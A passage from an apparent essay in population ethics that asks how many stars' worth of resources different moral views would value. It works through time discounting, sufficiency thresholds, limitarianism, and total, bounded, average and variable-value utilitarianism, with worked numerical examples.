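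That combination is hard to turn into a ranking of outcomes. Suppose three worlds differ only in whether Linda exists and how well her life goes. In the first she never exists, in the second she has a decent life, and in the third she has a wonderful one. If adding a happy person makes a world neither better nor worse, the first world seems to be exactly as good as each of the others. But the third is better than the second, because it is better for Linda. These judgments violate transitivity. A defender can say that the first world is not better than, worse than, or equal to the others, but this violates completeness. The gamble method requires both transitivity and completeness, so a view like this has no exact returns curve.

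A fixed list of people avoids the problem because Linda is not on it. But if Linda is born, she becomes an existing person with the same claim as anyone else, and the list must grow to include her. Since most people want children, the list may grow with each generation. A civilisation could spread across the galaxy this way even if nobody in it thought that creating happy people was good in itself.

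### Why people discount the future

A pure time preference gives wellbeing less weight just because it comes later. If the rate is δ a year, wellbeing t years from now has weight exp(−δt). At 1% a year, a happy life a century from now counts 37% as much as the same life today, and a life a thousand years from now counts about 1/22,000 as much.

A person can also discount their own future. At 3% a year, which Bostrom uses as a medium rate, an endless life is worth only 33 undiscounted years. Adding this rate to his simple model, with value otherwise proportional to years, lowers the acceptable risk of death from 97% to 44%.

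Economists have other reasons to discount, and it is easy to mix them up with pure time preference. The Ramsey formula, named after Frank Ramsey, gives the rate for future goods and services as

r = δ + ρg,

where g is the growth rate of consumption and ρ is the elasticity of marginal utility from the last section. With ρ = 1.26 and growth of 1.6%, rising incomes alone justify a discount rate of about 2% on future dollars. But it is no reason to care less about a future headache. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, treats the two justifications separately and finds both inadequate for climate policy.

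Another reason to discount the future is that there may be no one around to benefit. The economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1% in his review of climate change, only to allow for the chance of human extinction. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, report that Parfit would instead count this risk directly in the expected costs and benefits. This works better for a returns curve, which shows the value of resources that someone gets to use. A constant risk is also implausible over long periods. At 0.1% a year, humanity would have only a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000 years, but a civilisation spread across many star systems would probably be much harder to wipe out.

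Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" in 1928 and blamed it on a weak imagination. But Beard and Kaczmarek quote another passage in which he pictures the world in perspective, with human beings in the foreground and stars "as small as three-penny bits", and applies the same perspective to time. The world will cool and everything will die, he wrote, but "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

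Most moral philosophers have agreed with Ramsey's 1928 view. They argue that a person's date of birth is no more relevant to how much their wellbeing matters than their race or sex. Mogensen replies in *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?* that we can care more about some people without thinking that others matter less in themselves. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else but doesn't think she has a higher moral status. Similarly, people may care more about their children than their grandchildren, and more about their grandchildren than about descendants in the year 3000.

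Parfit had two objections to this argument. The first was that family ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen disagrees, since it seems much worse to divert a runaway trolley onto your own child than onto a stranger. The second was that a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen accepts this, so his discount rate has to decline towards zero. A constant rate of 1.5% a year would make one person now count for as much as 1,710 people in 500 years. To justify that by kinship, we would also have to value one of our own above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers "an excessive degree of clan loyalty".

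Kinship seems to give no reason to discount other people's descendants. Mogensen replies that humanity sometimes acts as a group. Suppose two mothers each have a child who is drowning, alongside a third child who belongs to neither. The mothers can save only two of the children, and only by working together. Together they should save their own two, although neither mother alone has a reason to prefer the other's child to the third. Likewise, people now alive are, as a group, the parents of the next generation.

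In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) goes further and argues that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, even between strangers. In his main example, a woman in a bunker can stop either a missile that would kill 5,000 people in five days or one that would kill 6,000 people in 70 years. Many people he has asked would save the 5,000, which implies a discount rate of at least 0.26% a year if the rate is constant.

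Survey answers are less consistent. In a study by Shane Frederick that Lloyd discusses, the median respondent thought saving 324 lives in a hundred years was as good as saving 100 lives now, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Yet 64% said a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years were equally bad. Lloyd replies that people can think two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. If so, duties may be a poor guide to the returns curve, which shows how good outcomes are.

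Economists disagree too. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, asked experts on discounting to recommend a single long-term rate of pure time preference for public projects. Among 180 answers, the most common was zero, the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and the highest was 8%. About 38% of the experts chose a rate between 0 and 0.1%. Drupp and colleagues conclude that there is no broad consensus for a zero or near-zero rate, contrary to what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change claimed.

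### How a constant rate limits demand

Whatever its moral merits, a constant rate has a dramatic effect on Ben's demand for stars. Suppose ships leave Earth in all directions at a constant speed. After t years they have reached everything within a sphere whose radius is proportional to t, so the volume is proportional to t³. If stars are evenly spread and each produces the same value every year from the moment settlers arrive, the value produced in year t is also proportional to t³. Its discounted total is proportional to

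∫₀^∞ t³ exp(−δt) dt = 6/δ⁴.

The total is finite even if space and time are infinite, because an exponential eventually shrinks faster than any power of t grows. The share of it that arrives by year T is

1 − exp(−δT) × (1 + δT + (δT)²/2 + (δT)³/6).

When δT = 10, this share is 99%. So at a discount rate of 1% a year, 99% of all the value Ben could ever produce arrives within 1,000 years. Nothing travels faster than light, so that value must all come from within 1,000 light years of Earth. Stars in that region also keep producing value after year 1,000, which brings their share of the total to 99.7%.

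| Constant rate per year | Where the rate comes from | 99% of value arrives within | Lives in 1,000 years that count as much as one now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | economist William Nordhaus | 670 years | 3.3 million |
| 1% | round figure | 1,000 years | 22,000 |
| 0.5% | median in Drupp and colleagues | 2,000 years | 150 |
| 0.1% | Stern's allowance for extinction | 10,000 years | 2.7 |
| 0.01% | for comparison | 100,000 years | 1.1 |

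These times are also the greatest possible distances in light years. At 0.1%, the assumption that stars are evenly spread is no longer realistic, because the disc of the Milky Way is only a few thousand light years thick. The number of stars within reach therefore grows more slowly than t³, which tightens the bound.

At a discount rate of 1% a year, Ben is satiable, because the roughly ten million stars within 1,000 light years would give him nearly everything he wants. Those are about one in 10¹⁵ of the stars in the affectable universe. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away, and even at 0.1% a year, a star there counts for less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ as much as a nearby one. For Ben to care much about the edge of the affectable universe, his rate would have to be below about a ten-millionth of 1% a year. He might therefore sell distant galaxies to someone more patient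 for little in return.

But he would still not be content with common-sense utopia. If every star system is equally productive, one system alone gives him about 10⁻⁵ of the value he could get by expanding at the speed of light, compared with 10⁻²² if he does not discount. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the fraction is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Bostrom wrote in *Astronomical Waste* that some discounting would not change his conclusion that failing to settle space would be an enormous loss. These figures support that claim, although with discounting most of the loss would come from nearby stars instead of the distant galaxies in Bostrom's estimates.

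The bound barely depends on how value grows with resources. If value rose with the square of the number of stars, it would grow as t⁶, and at a discount rate of 1%, 99% of the discounted total would still arrive within about 1,460 years. To escape the bound, value has to keep growing exponentially forever, at least as fast as the discount rate. Technology might raise the value of each star by 1% a year for a while, but after 2,000 years of this each star would have to produce almost 500 million times as much value as at the start.

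If future people discount when they shouldn't, much potential value could be lost. Forethought warns that the best outcome on a discounting view may be only a small fraction as good as the best outcome on a view that doesn't discount. But impatient people might still come to want the distant stars. People in the year 3000 with Ben's 1% discount rate would care about the next 1,000 light years as much as he now cares about the first 1,000. They might keep expanding, and regret any deal in which Ben had given those stars away.

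### Discount rates that decline

If the discount rate declines over time, total value may no longer be bounded. When resources grow as t³, the discounted total is finite only if the weight on future wellbeing eventually falls faster than roughly 1/t⁴. For example, a weight of 1/(1 + 0.01t) starts with a discount rate of 1% a year, which then falls towards zero. This gives wellbeing in 1,000 years a weight of 9%, compared with 0.005% at a constant 1% rate. With this weight, doubling a long time horizon multiplies the total by about eight, so most of the value comes late in whatever period physics allows.

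The bound also fails if the weight levels off above zero, and Lloyd argues that the weight must do so. With a constant discount rate of 1% a year, saving one person today would be better than saving a billion people in 2,100 years, which he finds extremely implausible. He thinks we owe a general duty to everybody, which remains after the extra duty we owe to people near us in time has faded. Mogensen's argument from kinship also implies that the weight levels off, because a remote descendant eventually counts as much as a stranger, but not less.

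Even a tiny minimum weight makes a big difference. Suppose the weight starts at 1 and falls by about 1% a year until it levels off at one thousandth. After about 1,250 years, the minimum has added as much to the total as the ordinary discounted part ever will. If the minimum is one millionth, this takes about 7,000 years. From then on, Ben's demand grows almost exactly as it would if he didn't discount at all.

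The usual objection to declining discount rates is that they make plans inconsistent. A society might decide to prevent a large harm in 200 years instead of a smaller one in 150, then change its mind as the smaller harm gets close. The philosopher John Broome considers such inconsistency irrational in policymaking. Mogensen replies that a society is not one person, and that later generations can reasonably have different loyalties because they have different children. If he is right, the best moral arguments for favouring the near future support the kind of discounting that leaves demand unlimited.

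Uncertainty about the right rate has a similar effect. Suppose a planner gives every expert in Drupp and colleagues' survey an equal say and averages the weights that their rates imply. The 38% who chose 0.1% or less would alone bring the average weight on wellbeing in 1,000 years to at least 14%. If the planner averaged the rates instead and used 1.1%, the weight would be about 0.002%. When the weights are averaged, the experts with the lowest rates account for most of the weight on the distant future, and the average can never fall below the share of experts who chose exactly zero.

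## Sufficiency and other thresholds

Someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever live may still want only a small share of the stars, if what matters is that each person has enough. Philosophers call this view sufficientarianism. Its best-known statement is Harry Frankfurt's *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), where he argued against the idea that economic equality is valuable in itself. If everyone had enough, he wrote, "it would be of no moral consequence whether one had more than others". By enough he meant enough for a good life, not just enough to get by.

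*Why sufficiency is not enough* (Casal 2007) splits the sufficiency view into two claims. The positive thesis is that it matters a great deal whether people have enough. The negative thesis is that some other concerns about distribution, such as equality, don't matter. Most of the controversy is about the negative thesis, and the shape of the returns curve depends on how one reads it. It could mean that benefits to people who already have enough are worthless, in which case the curve is flat once everyone has enough. Or it could mean only that nobody above the threshold has priority over anyone else above it, in which case further benefits still count and the curve could keep rising.

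*Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (Crisp 2003) defends a version that allows the second reading. Crisp argues against the priority view, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. In his Beverly Hills case, you can give fine wine either to ten rich people whose wellbeing is 80 or to 10,000 super-rich people at 90, and each recipient gains two points. Crisp sees no reason to favour the ten just because they are worse off. In another case, you can either raise ten people in pain from 1 to 51 or raise 15,000 people from 98 to 99 by giving each a really good chocolate. If the priority view's weight for each extra point falls steadily from 100 at the bottom to 1 at the top, relieving the pain is worth 37,750 and the chocolates are worth 45,000.

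To avoid this result, Crisp asks what an impartial and compassionate spectator would care about. Non-trivial benefits to people below the level at which compassion ends have absolute priority over any benefits above it, and matter more the worse off those people are. Above that level nobody has priority, and Crisp thinks utilitarianism is a plausible guide. But a utilitarian still wants every star after everyone has reached that level. This kind of sufficientarian therefore values resources as Ben does, except that they are committed to bringing everyone up to that level first.

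### What to count below the line

Suppose everyone needs the same resources to have enough, and wellbeing rises in proportion to resources. Sufficientarian views then produce quite different curves.

| What matters | Curve for one person | Curve for a fixed population |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people with enough | one step, at the line | many small steps, then flat once all have enough |
| Total shortfall | straight rise, then flat | straight rise, then flat |
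| Shortfall, weighted towards the worst off | rise that slows, then flat | rise that slows, then flat |
| Several lines, with less weight above each | straight segments, each less steep | the same, and still rising above the top line |

Maximizing the number of people who have enough can require taking from the worst off. Suppose enough is 10 units, Carl has 1 and Dora has 9. Giving Carl's only unit to Dora raises the number of people with enough from zero to one. Benbaji (2005), in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, adds that if two people can't reach the threshold, this counting rule makes it irrelevant that one dies painfully at age ten and the other painlessly at age twenty. He finds this obviously unacceptable and thinks the rule is an uncharitable reading of the doctrine.

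Minimising the total shortfall removes the reason to rob Carl, but it gives no reason to favour him over Dora for a spare unit. Squaring each person's shortfall before adding them up does, because a unit cuts Carl's squared shortfall from 81 to 64 and Dora's only from 1 to 0. Even so, enough small shortfalls could outweigh a terrible one. Crisp considers a choice between freeing one person from a torture chamber and relieving the migraines of several thousand people just below the threshold. He replies that his principle can give great weight to the size of each benefit.

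Giving absolute priority to people below the minimum causes a different problem. *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (Widerquist, 2010) argues that in a world with rare diseases and accidents that are hard to prevent, all discretionary spending would go to harder and harder cases, and nobody could consume anything above the minimum. Suppose each doubling of the health budget halves the number of people who fall below the line, from 1,000 to 500 to 250. The view looks satiable because most of the value comes from the early doublings, but someone who gives absolute priority to the last few patients would spend nothing on anything else while more health spending could help them. They might still give up resources in distant galaxies, which can do little for a patient on Earth.

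Benbaji (2006), in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, gives up absolute priority and sets at least three thresholds. The lowest marks the loss of the capacities that make someone a person, the next separates pain from its absence, and the highest marks the point where further benefits are luxuries. The more thresholds a person is below, the more a benefit to them counts. If the weights were 4, 3, 2 and 1 from the lowest range to the highest, a unit of benefit to someone in the luxury range would count a quarter as much as a unit to someone below every threshold.

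Other recent versions differ over what happens above the line. Liam Shields replaces the negative thesis with a "shift thesis", on which the weight of our reasons to benefit people changes differently once they have enough, so the curve must bend at the line but need not go flat. Robert Huseby has proposed two lines, one at basic needs and a higher one where people can be content with their lives. He has also explored the view that only shortfalls from a sufficient level of welfare matter, which makes the curve flat above that level.

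### A fixed stock and a changing population

The curves in the table are for a fixed population. To see what happens when the population changes, suppose a society has 1,000 units of resources a year and each person needs 10 to have enough.

| People | Equal share | Most who can have enough | Smallest total shortfall | Extra people with enough if the stock doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
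| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 100 | 3,000 | 100 |

Doubling the stock achieves nothing if there are 50 or 100 people. If there are 200, doubling it gives everyone enough, and any further increase is useless. For any fixed population, there is a stock beyond which there is no demand for more.

If creating another person who has enough counts as a gain, more resources always add value. The best population is always one person for every 10 units, so a million units would support 100,000 people. The value curve is a straight line, like Ben's. At one megawatt each, the generous standard of living used earlier for ordinary wants, a star like the Sun could give almost 4 × 10²⁰ people enough, and a second such star could support as many more. Everyone would live exactly at the threshold, because resources that lift someone above it could support a new person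 instead. The curve stays straight if the bar for new lives is higher. If a new person counts as a gain only with 20 units, a million units support 50,000 people instead of 100,000, but doubling the stock still doubles the value.

Someone who minimises the total shortfall has no reason to create anyone. The 101st person adds 10 units of shortfall, while an empty world has none. Extinction scores as well as a common-sense utopia in which everyone has enough, and better than a galaxy of happy people in which one person falls short. This view can't be placed on a scale that puts extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, because on this view the best feasible future is no better than extinction.

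Formal work on sufficiency often doesn't address how value changes with population size. *Haves and Have-Nots* (Chambers and Ye, 2023), for example, derives a counting rule from a short list of axioms but assumes a fixed population. A sufficientarian who wants modest demands without indifference to extinction could say that whoever exists should have enough, and find a separate reason for wanting humanity to continue. That reason would then determine how many stars' worth of resources would be useful on this view.

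### Where to draw the line

Richard Arneson, a defender of the priority view, asks why the threshold should be at one level and not slightly higher or lower. Wellbeing seems to vary smoothly, so it is odd for a tiny improvement to make a huge moral difference. Cato and Chung, in *Welfarism and Continuity in Ethical Theory*, connect the demand for continuity with Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) finds almost no discussion in the literature of how to choose the threshold, although nobody can apply a sufficientarian rule without one.

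Crisp sets the sufficiency threshold at the point where a spectator would stop feeling compassion. Benbaji objects that a spectator's emotions need reasons, so Arneson can ask why compassion stops there. Benbaji also describes a dilemma for views that combine a single threshold with absolute priority for people below it. If the threshold is low, the difference between people who barely have enough and people who live in bliss doesn't count. If it is high, a tiny benefit to someone just below it outweighs an enormous benefit to many people just above it.

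His own defence is that some moral differences are all-or-nothing even though the facts they depend on vary by degree. The capacities that make someone a person come in degrees, for example, but the loss that ends someone's personhood is not a small one. He also argues that most people already accept a threshold, because they think meeting a need comes before satisfying a mere want, and a need matters morally only if the person would be badly off without it. This argument is weaker than the one about personhood. A supporter of the priority view can explain why needs come first without a threshold, by saying that meeting them brings large benefits to people who are doing badly.

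A less ambitious response is to set the threshold by fair democratic procedures, a proposal by Dick Timmer that *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* cites. Another is to let priority fade gradually to zero as people approach the threshold, so that a small error in placing it matters little. Chambers and Ye suggest treating the threshold as random and counting the expected number of people who reach it, which also smooths the curve. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 15 units, one person's curve rises in a straight line between those points instead of jumping in a single step.

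The exact level of a sufficiency threshold hardly matters for dividing galaxies, as long as the threshold stays fixed. Even if the right threshold were a thousand times higher than one megawatt per person, ten billion people would need only one part in 38 million of the Sun's output.

### Inequality above the line

The negative thesis is hard to accept if everyone on Earth has enough and one person owns every galaxy except our own, because it implies that the rest of humanity has no complaint about the distribution. According to Farrelly's (2007) summary in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, Casal concludes that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but can't replace them. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* makes the practical objection that Frankfurt dismissed worries about inequality even though researchers had studied its social effects, including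 effects on health, for two decades.

Sufficientarians can count the effects of inequality whenever they push someone below the threshold, without caring about the gap itself. Which effects count depends on what having enough includes. Axelsen and Nielsen argue in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress* that people have enough when they are free from duress, and that inequality among such people is not unjust. On that account, people who live at the mercy of a galaxy owner arguably don't have enough, however comfortable they are.

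Larry Temkin answers the Beverly Hills case in *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003). He thinks undeserved inequality is unfair wherever it occurs, but by Benbaji's account he also thinks it matters more at low levels than at high ones. That would explain why the wine seems unimportant even if equality still matters. Shields is more cautious than Frankfurt. *Why not More Equality?* describes him as agnostic about inequalities above the threshold rather than indifferent to them.

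Limitarianism adds an upper limit on how much wealth anyone should hold. Robeyns (2017), in *Having too much*, places it roughly where more money no longer helps a person to flourish. She argues that, in the world as it is, large fortunes threaten political equality and could meet urgent needs instead, not that being rich is bad in itself. Above the limit, more wealth adds no value for its owner, and its value to society can fall because a fortune brings political power even if the owner never spends it.

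A society can limit private wealth and still use resources beyond what individuals may hold. If nobody may hold more than 20 units, 50 people can hold at most 1,000 in total. With a stock of a million, the other 999,000 could go to science, wilderness or new people. In a future without urgent needs, Robeyns's second argument would no longer apply, but the argument from political equality would remain and might be stronger, since one person could own far more than anyone does now. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* (Hickey, 2023) argues that sufficientarians have good reasons to adopt such a limit as well. Meijers (2023) thinks the main arguments for a limit also have force between generations, but notes that they raise the question of which allocation principle to use.

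### Plenty, scarcity and rising lines

When resources cover every threshold, dividing them is easy. Each person gets enough, and the remainder can go to someone like Ben with little or no loss to people whose curves are flat above the line. This division could last a very long time if the population is stable. But if a population of ten billion, using one megawatt per person, grew by 1% a year, it would need the Sun's entire output after about 2,450 years.

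Sufficientarians disagree about how to divide resources when there isn't enough for everyone to reach the threshold. Suppose 200 people need 10 units each and only 1,000 units are available. Maximising the number of people who have enough means giving 10 units each to 100 people and nothing to the others. Minimising the total shortfall allows any division of the 1,000 units that gives nobody more than 10, and giving extra weight to the worst off leads to 5 units each. A person who gets no benefit from anything below 10 units would prefer a fair lottery for the 10-unit shares to a guaranteed 5 units.

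Everything so far assumes a fixed line, but people's idea of enough may rise with the living standards around them. Suppose the average person has a quarter of what now counts as enough. With a fixed line, average resources must grow fourfold to reach it. If the line rises with the square root of average resources, they must grow sixteenfold, which is still tiny on a cosmic scale. If the line rises in proportion to the average, no amount of growth is enough.

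Many European statistics use a proportional line, set at 60% of median income. A society on its own can put everyone above such a line by dividing what it has equally, so it needs no extra resources. Richer neighbours can put people below a proportional line, though this can depend on whether the line is based on the mean or the median. Suppose nine people have 10 units each and a tenth person has 910. The mean is 100 and the median is 10, so nine people fall below a line at 60% of the mean, which is 60, but nobody falls below a line at 60% of the median, which is 6.

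People with a proportional line could therefore lose by giving away galaxies they can't use, if the new owners become much richer than they are. But if Ben fills his galaxies with people who live at the same standard as everyone else, the mean and median don't change, so he gets his extra lives without pushing anyone below the line.

Crisp asks whether the sufficiency threshold would rise if the spectator knew of trillions of beings far better off than anyone on this planet. He finds the question hard, but his intuition is that "eighty years of high-quality life on this planet is enough" for any being. Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, proposes two thresholds. One is static, so it would protect a fixed minimum even if the other changed.

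Crisp's answer implies that people who die after eighty good years have no special claim to more, even if their neighbours live for 1,400. Benbaji, by contrast, thinks that anyone who needs a life-saving drug is badly off at that moment, however good their life has been. A thousand-year-old who needs treatment would then be below the sufficiency threshold, so keeping people above it takes resources for as long as they can go on living. For a fixed population, this might still take few stars, because the energy stored in one star could support even very long lives.

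## Total utilitarianism and views that put a ceiling on value

According to total utilitarianism, one world is better than another if the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it adds up to a larger sum. It is the standard example of a view on which value is linear in resources. Many people accept it when the numbers are small but can't believe what it implies about resources on the scale of galaxies. Some of them still add up wellbeing but put a ceiling on how much value the total can have.

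### Why value might be linear

The case for value growing linearly starts from a single life. If a woman on a distant planet has close friends, work she enjoys and a long old age, her life is just as good for her in a nearly empty universe as in one with a trillion other happy planets she will never hear of. If two planets like hers were worth less than twice as much as one, someone's happiness would have to count for less than someone else's, and Ben can't see whose it would be.

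The principle behind this is separability, which Tarsney and Thomas (2024) define for groups of people in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. If group Z will exist whatever we do, then group X together with Z is better than group Y together with Z exactly when X alone is better than Y alone. Total utilitarianism satisfies this because each region adds its own amount to the sum. So once Ben has found the most valuable use of one region, he can do no better than repeat it everywhere, and twice as many regions hold twice the value.

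Giving up separability has odd results. Beckstead (2013) argues against views on which additional lives have diminishing value, partly by using a case about an asteroid defence system. World leaders decide to build the system, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that people from an unreachable part of the universe planted life on Earth, and that a great many of those people had wonderful lives. If happy lives add less value the more of them there have been, this discovery is a reason to spend less on the asteroid defence, yet it is hard to believe that the discovery could be relevant.

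Like total utilitarianism, the priority view and critical-level utilitarianism are linear. The priority view also adds up value across people. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount c from each life's wellbeing before adding, so a new life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above c. In the earlier example, a life on r units of resources had wellbeing √r − 1, and giving each person 4 units produced the highest total. With a critical level of 1, the best amount is 16 units each. There are then a quarter as many people, and each unit of resources produces half as much value, but doubling the resources still doubles the value.

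Moorhouse and MacAskill limit their claim that value is linear in resources to very large scales and the best use of resources. On this view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the attainable value, unless someone also put the other galaxies to very good use. Even filling all of them with ordinary happy people might fall short of that total, because the best uses of matter and energy may be far better than typical ones. In one survey they cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On a linear view, using every star at 1% of the best possible efficiency achieves 1% of the attainable value. If value has a low ceiling, the same future could be nearly perfect, because the quantity of resources makes up for the waste.

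### The case for a ceiling

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) compares a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. According to common sense, the guarantee is better no matter how good the gamble's best outcome might be.

The common-sense judgment is quite weak, since it implies only that common-sense utopia is worth at least a thousandth as much as any other future. But because it covers every possible future, it implies a ceiling on value. Eva, for example, counts everyone's happiness as Ben does but accepts this judgment. If she values x star systems, each with a common-sense utopia, at 1 − exp(−x/1000), one system provides about a thousandth of the maximum value. She reaches 99% with about 4,600 systems, which is less than one in 10¹⁸ of the stars in the affectable universe.

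A ceiling also helps with the St Petersburg paradox. Someone offers to toss a coin until it lands heads, and to create 2 happy planets if that happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The expected number of happy planets is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Ben should therefore give up any finite number of happy planets to play, even though half of all games produce only two. If value is 1 − exp(−n/1000) for n planets, the game is exactly as good as about ten planets for certain.

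Problems can arise even when expected values are finite. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are about to die and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and the devil then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket that gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and you die that night.

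Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory prefers even the tiniest chance of a large enough gain to any sure thing, which other philosophers call fanaticism. A timid theory allows someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny drop in probability. The remaining theories violate transitivity. A theory that ranks gambles by expected value is reckless if value has no ceiling and timid if it has one.

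If Eva values t years of life at 1 − exp(−t/1000), she takes four of the devil's deals, which give her a 0.996 probability of living 10,000 years, and refuses the fifth. Her refusal seems sensible, but it means she would turn down 100,000 years, or any longer life, to avoid lowering that probability by a tenth of a percentage point. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity implausible for many kinds of goods and think it tends to require extreme risk aversion.

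Ben can also try to avoid fanaticism without a ceiling, either by treating very small probabilities as zero or by judging the long shot to be better but still wrong to take. These responses change how he handles gambles, but he would still want every star if he could have them for certain. The paradoxes therefore support a ceiling most strongly for people who rank gambles by expected value and think we should always choose the best one.

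### Bounded, average and variable-value views

*Beyond Existential Risk* defines a class of views called bounded total utilitarianism, on which the value of an outcome is

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ).

Here vᵢ is the wellbeing of person i, and f is a function that always increases but never exceeds some upper limit. Another happy life always makes the world better, but by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the total grows. The ceiling is on the value of the world, so there may be no limit to how good a life can be for the person living it. Eva holds a view of this kind. Whether such a view is satiable depends on how high the ceiling is and what else already exists.

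Other views reject the simple sum because of what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Total utilitarianism implies that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Average utilitarianism avoids this by dividing the sum by the number of people. Tarsney and Thomas give the example of ten billion people with wellbeing 1. We can either raise all of them to 2 or create new people with wellbeing 1.5. On the total view, creating new people is better if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them, but on the average view it is always worse, because the average would stay below 1.5 instead of rising to 2.

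On the average view, if nobody else exists, the shape of the returns curve depends on how a single life's wellbeing grows with resources. If wellbeing has a low ceiling, the resources of one star can bring a population very close to the highest possible average. But if some possible being's wellbeing rose in proportion to its resources, the average would be highest when that being had everything, and the returns curve would be a straight line.

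Variable-value views are a compromise between the total view and the average view. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the idea that extra people add more value when there are few people than when there are many. A simple version multiplies average wellbeing by a function g of population size, which rises steeply at first and then levels off. This makes it work like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng discussed the same formula under the name Theory X′.

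How soon g levels off makes a big difference. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, start from the judgment, which most people would share, that adding one more happy present-day professor would not make the world worse. They assume this would still be true if humanity had a vast future full of people much happier than the professor. Adding the professor would then lower the average slightly, so the gain from having one more person must make up for it, which is possible only if g levels off very slowly.

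They then compare ten billion very happy people with a larger population at 1% of their wellbeing. On the total view, the larger population is better if it has more than 1 trillion people. On the variable-value view that fits the professor case, the threshold is 1.3 trillion. On a view that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each one slightly less weight than the person before, it is 1.13 trillion. People who find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant would probably dislike these results almost as much.

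A view can be close to the total view for populations in the trillions and still be satiable. With Spears and Stefánsson's minimum setting and a g that levels off exponentially, about 11 trillion people are enough for 99% of the value that population size can add. Even if they were all alive at once and each used one megawatt, they would need only one part in 35 million of the Sun's output.

However, the minimum setting depends on how large a future they assume. Suppose future people are on average twice as well off as the professor. Adding the professor then avoids making things worse only if g rises by at least 0.5% when the population grows by 1%. For this to hold at every population size, g must grow at least as fast as the square root of the population, so it can't have a ceiling. Anyone who accepts a ceiling must therefore say that adding the professor to a large enough and happy enough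 world would make things worse. This conclusion is uncomfortable, although our intuitions about the professor may be unreliable for populations that fill galaxies.

### When the ceiling applies to the whole universe

Average, variable-value and bounded total views are normally about everyone who ever exists, including people and animals we can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas call them the background population, and show that a large enough background can make a view that isn't linear behave like one that is. If p background lives have average wellbeing c, adding n lives with average wellbeing w changes the overall average by

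n(w − c) / (p + n).

When n is much smaller than p, this is approximately n(w − c)/p, which is linear in n. By their theorem, the average view ranks outcomes as critical-level utilitarianism does when the background population is large enough, with c as the critical level. For example, ten people with wellbeing 1 have a lower average than two people with wellbeing 4 but a higher total. With more than 30 background lives at wellbeing 0, adding the ten is better on the average view too. Variable-value views also turn into this critical-level view when the background is large enough.

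Earth's past alone supplies a large background population. Tarsney and Thomas assume 10¹¹ wild mammals at any time, a tenth of which die each year, which gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals since the dinosaurs died out. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a human, cuts the mammal figure to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the number of people alive today.

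To see what difference this makes, they imagine ten billion people alive now with wellbeing 1 and a 50% risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives with wellbeing 2. They calculate how much wellbeing the present generation should give up to reduce the risk. The last column of the table restates their results for a sacrifice of 1%. The middle column shows how the gain from having a future population changes if that population doubles.

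| View and background | Effect of doubling the future population on the gain | Fall in risk that justifies a 1% sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no background | almost none | 1 in 200 |
| Average, 10¹³ lives at 0 | almost none | 1 in 400,000 |
| Average, 10²⁰ lives at 0 | almost doubles it | 1 in 2 billion |
| Total, any background | doubles it | 1 in 2 billion |

With 10¹³ background lives, preventing the catastrophe matters 2,000 times as much as with none, but a future twice as large is hardly any better. The stakes can therefore be high even when a larger future population adds little value. Value grows linearly with the future population only when the background population is much larger.

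The affectable universe could hold far more lives than Earth has had so far. Bostrom has estimated that a civilisation spread across the stars could support 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each. If there is no life elsewhere, the average view is satiable even when all past vertebrates count in the average. People using one megawatt each around a single Sun-like star could outnumber those vertebrates a hundred to one within about 13,000 years, which would achieve 99% of the possible gain in the average.

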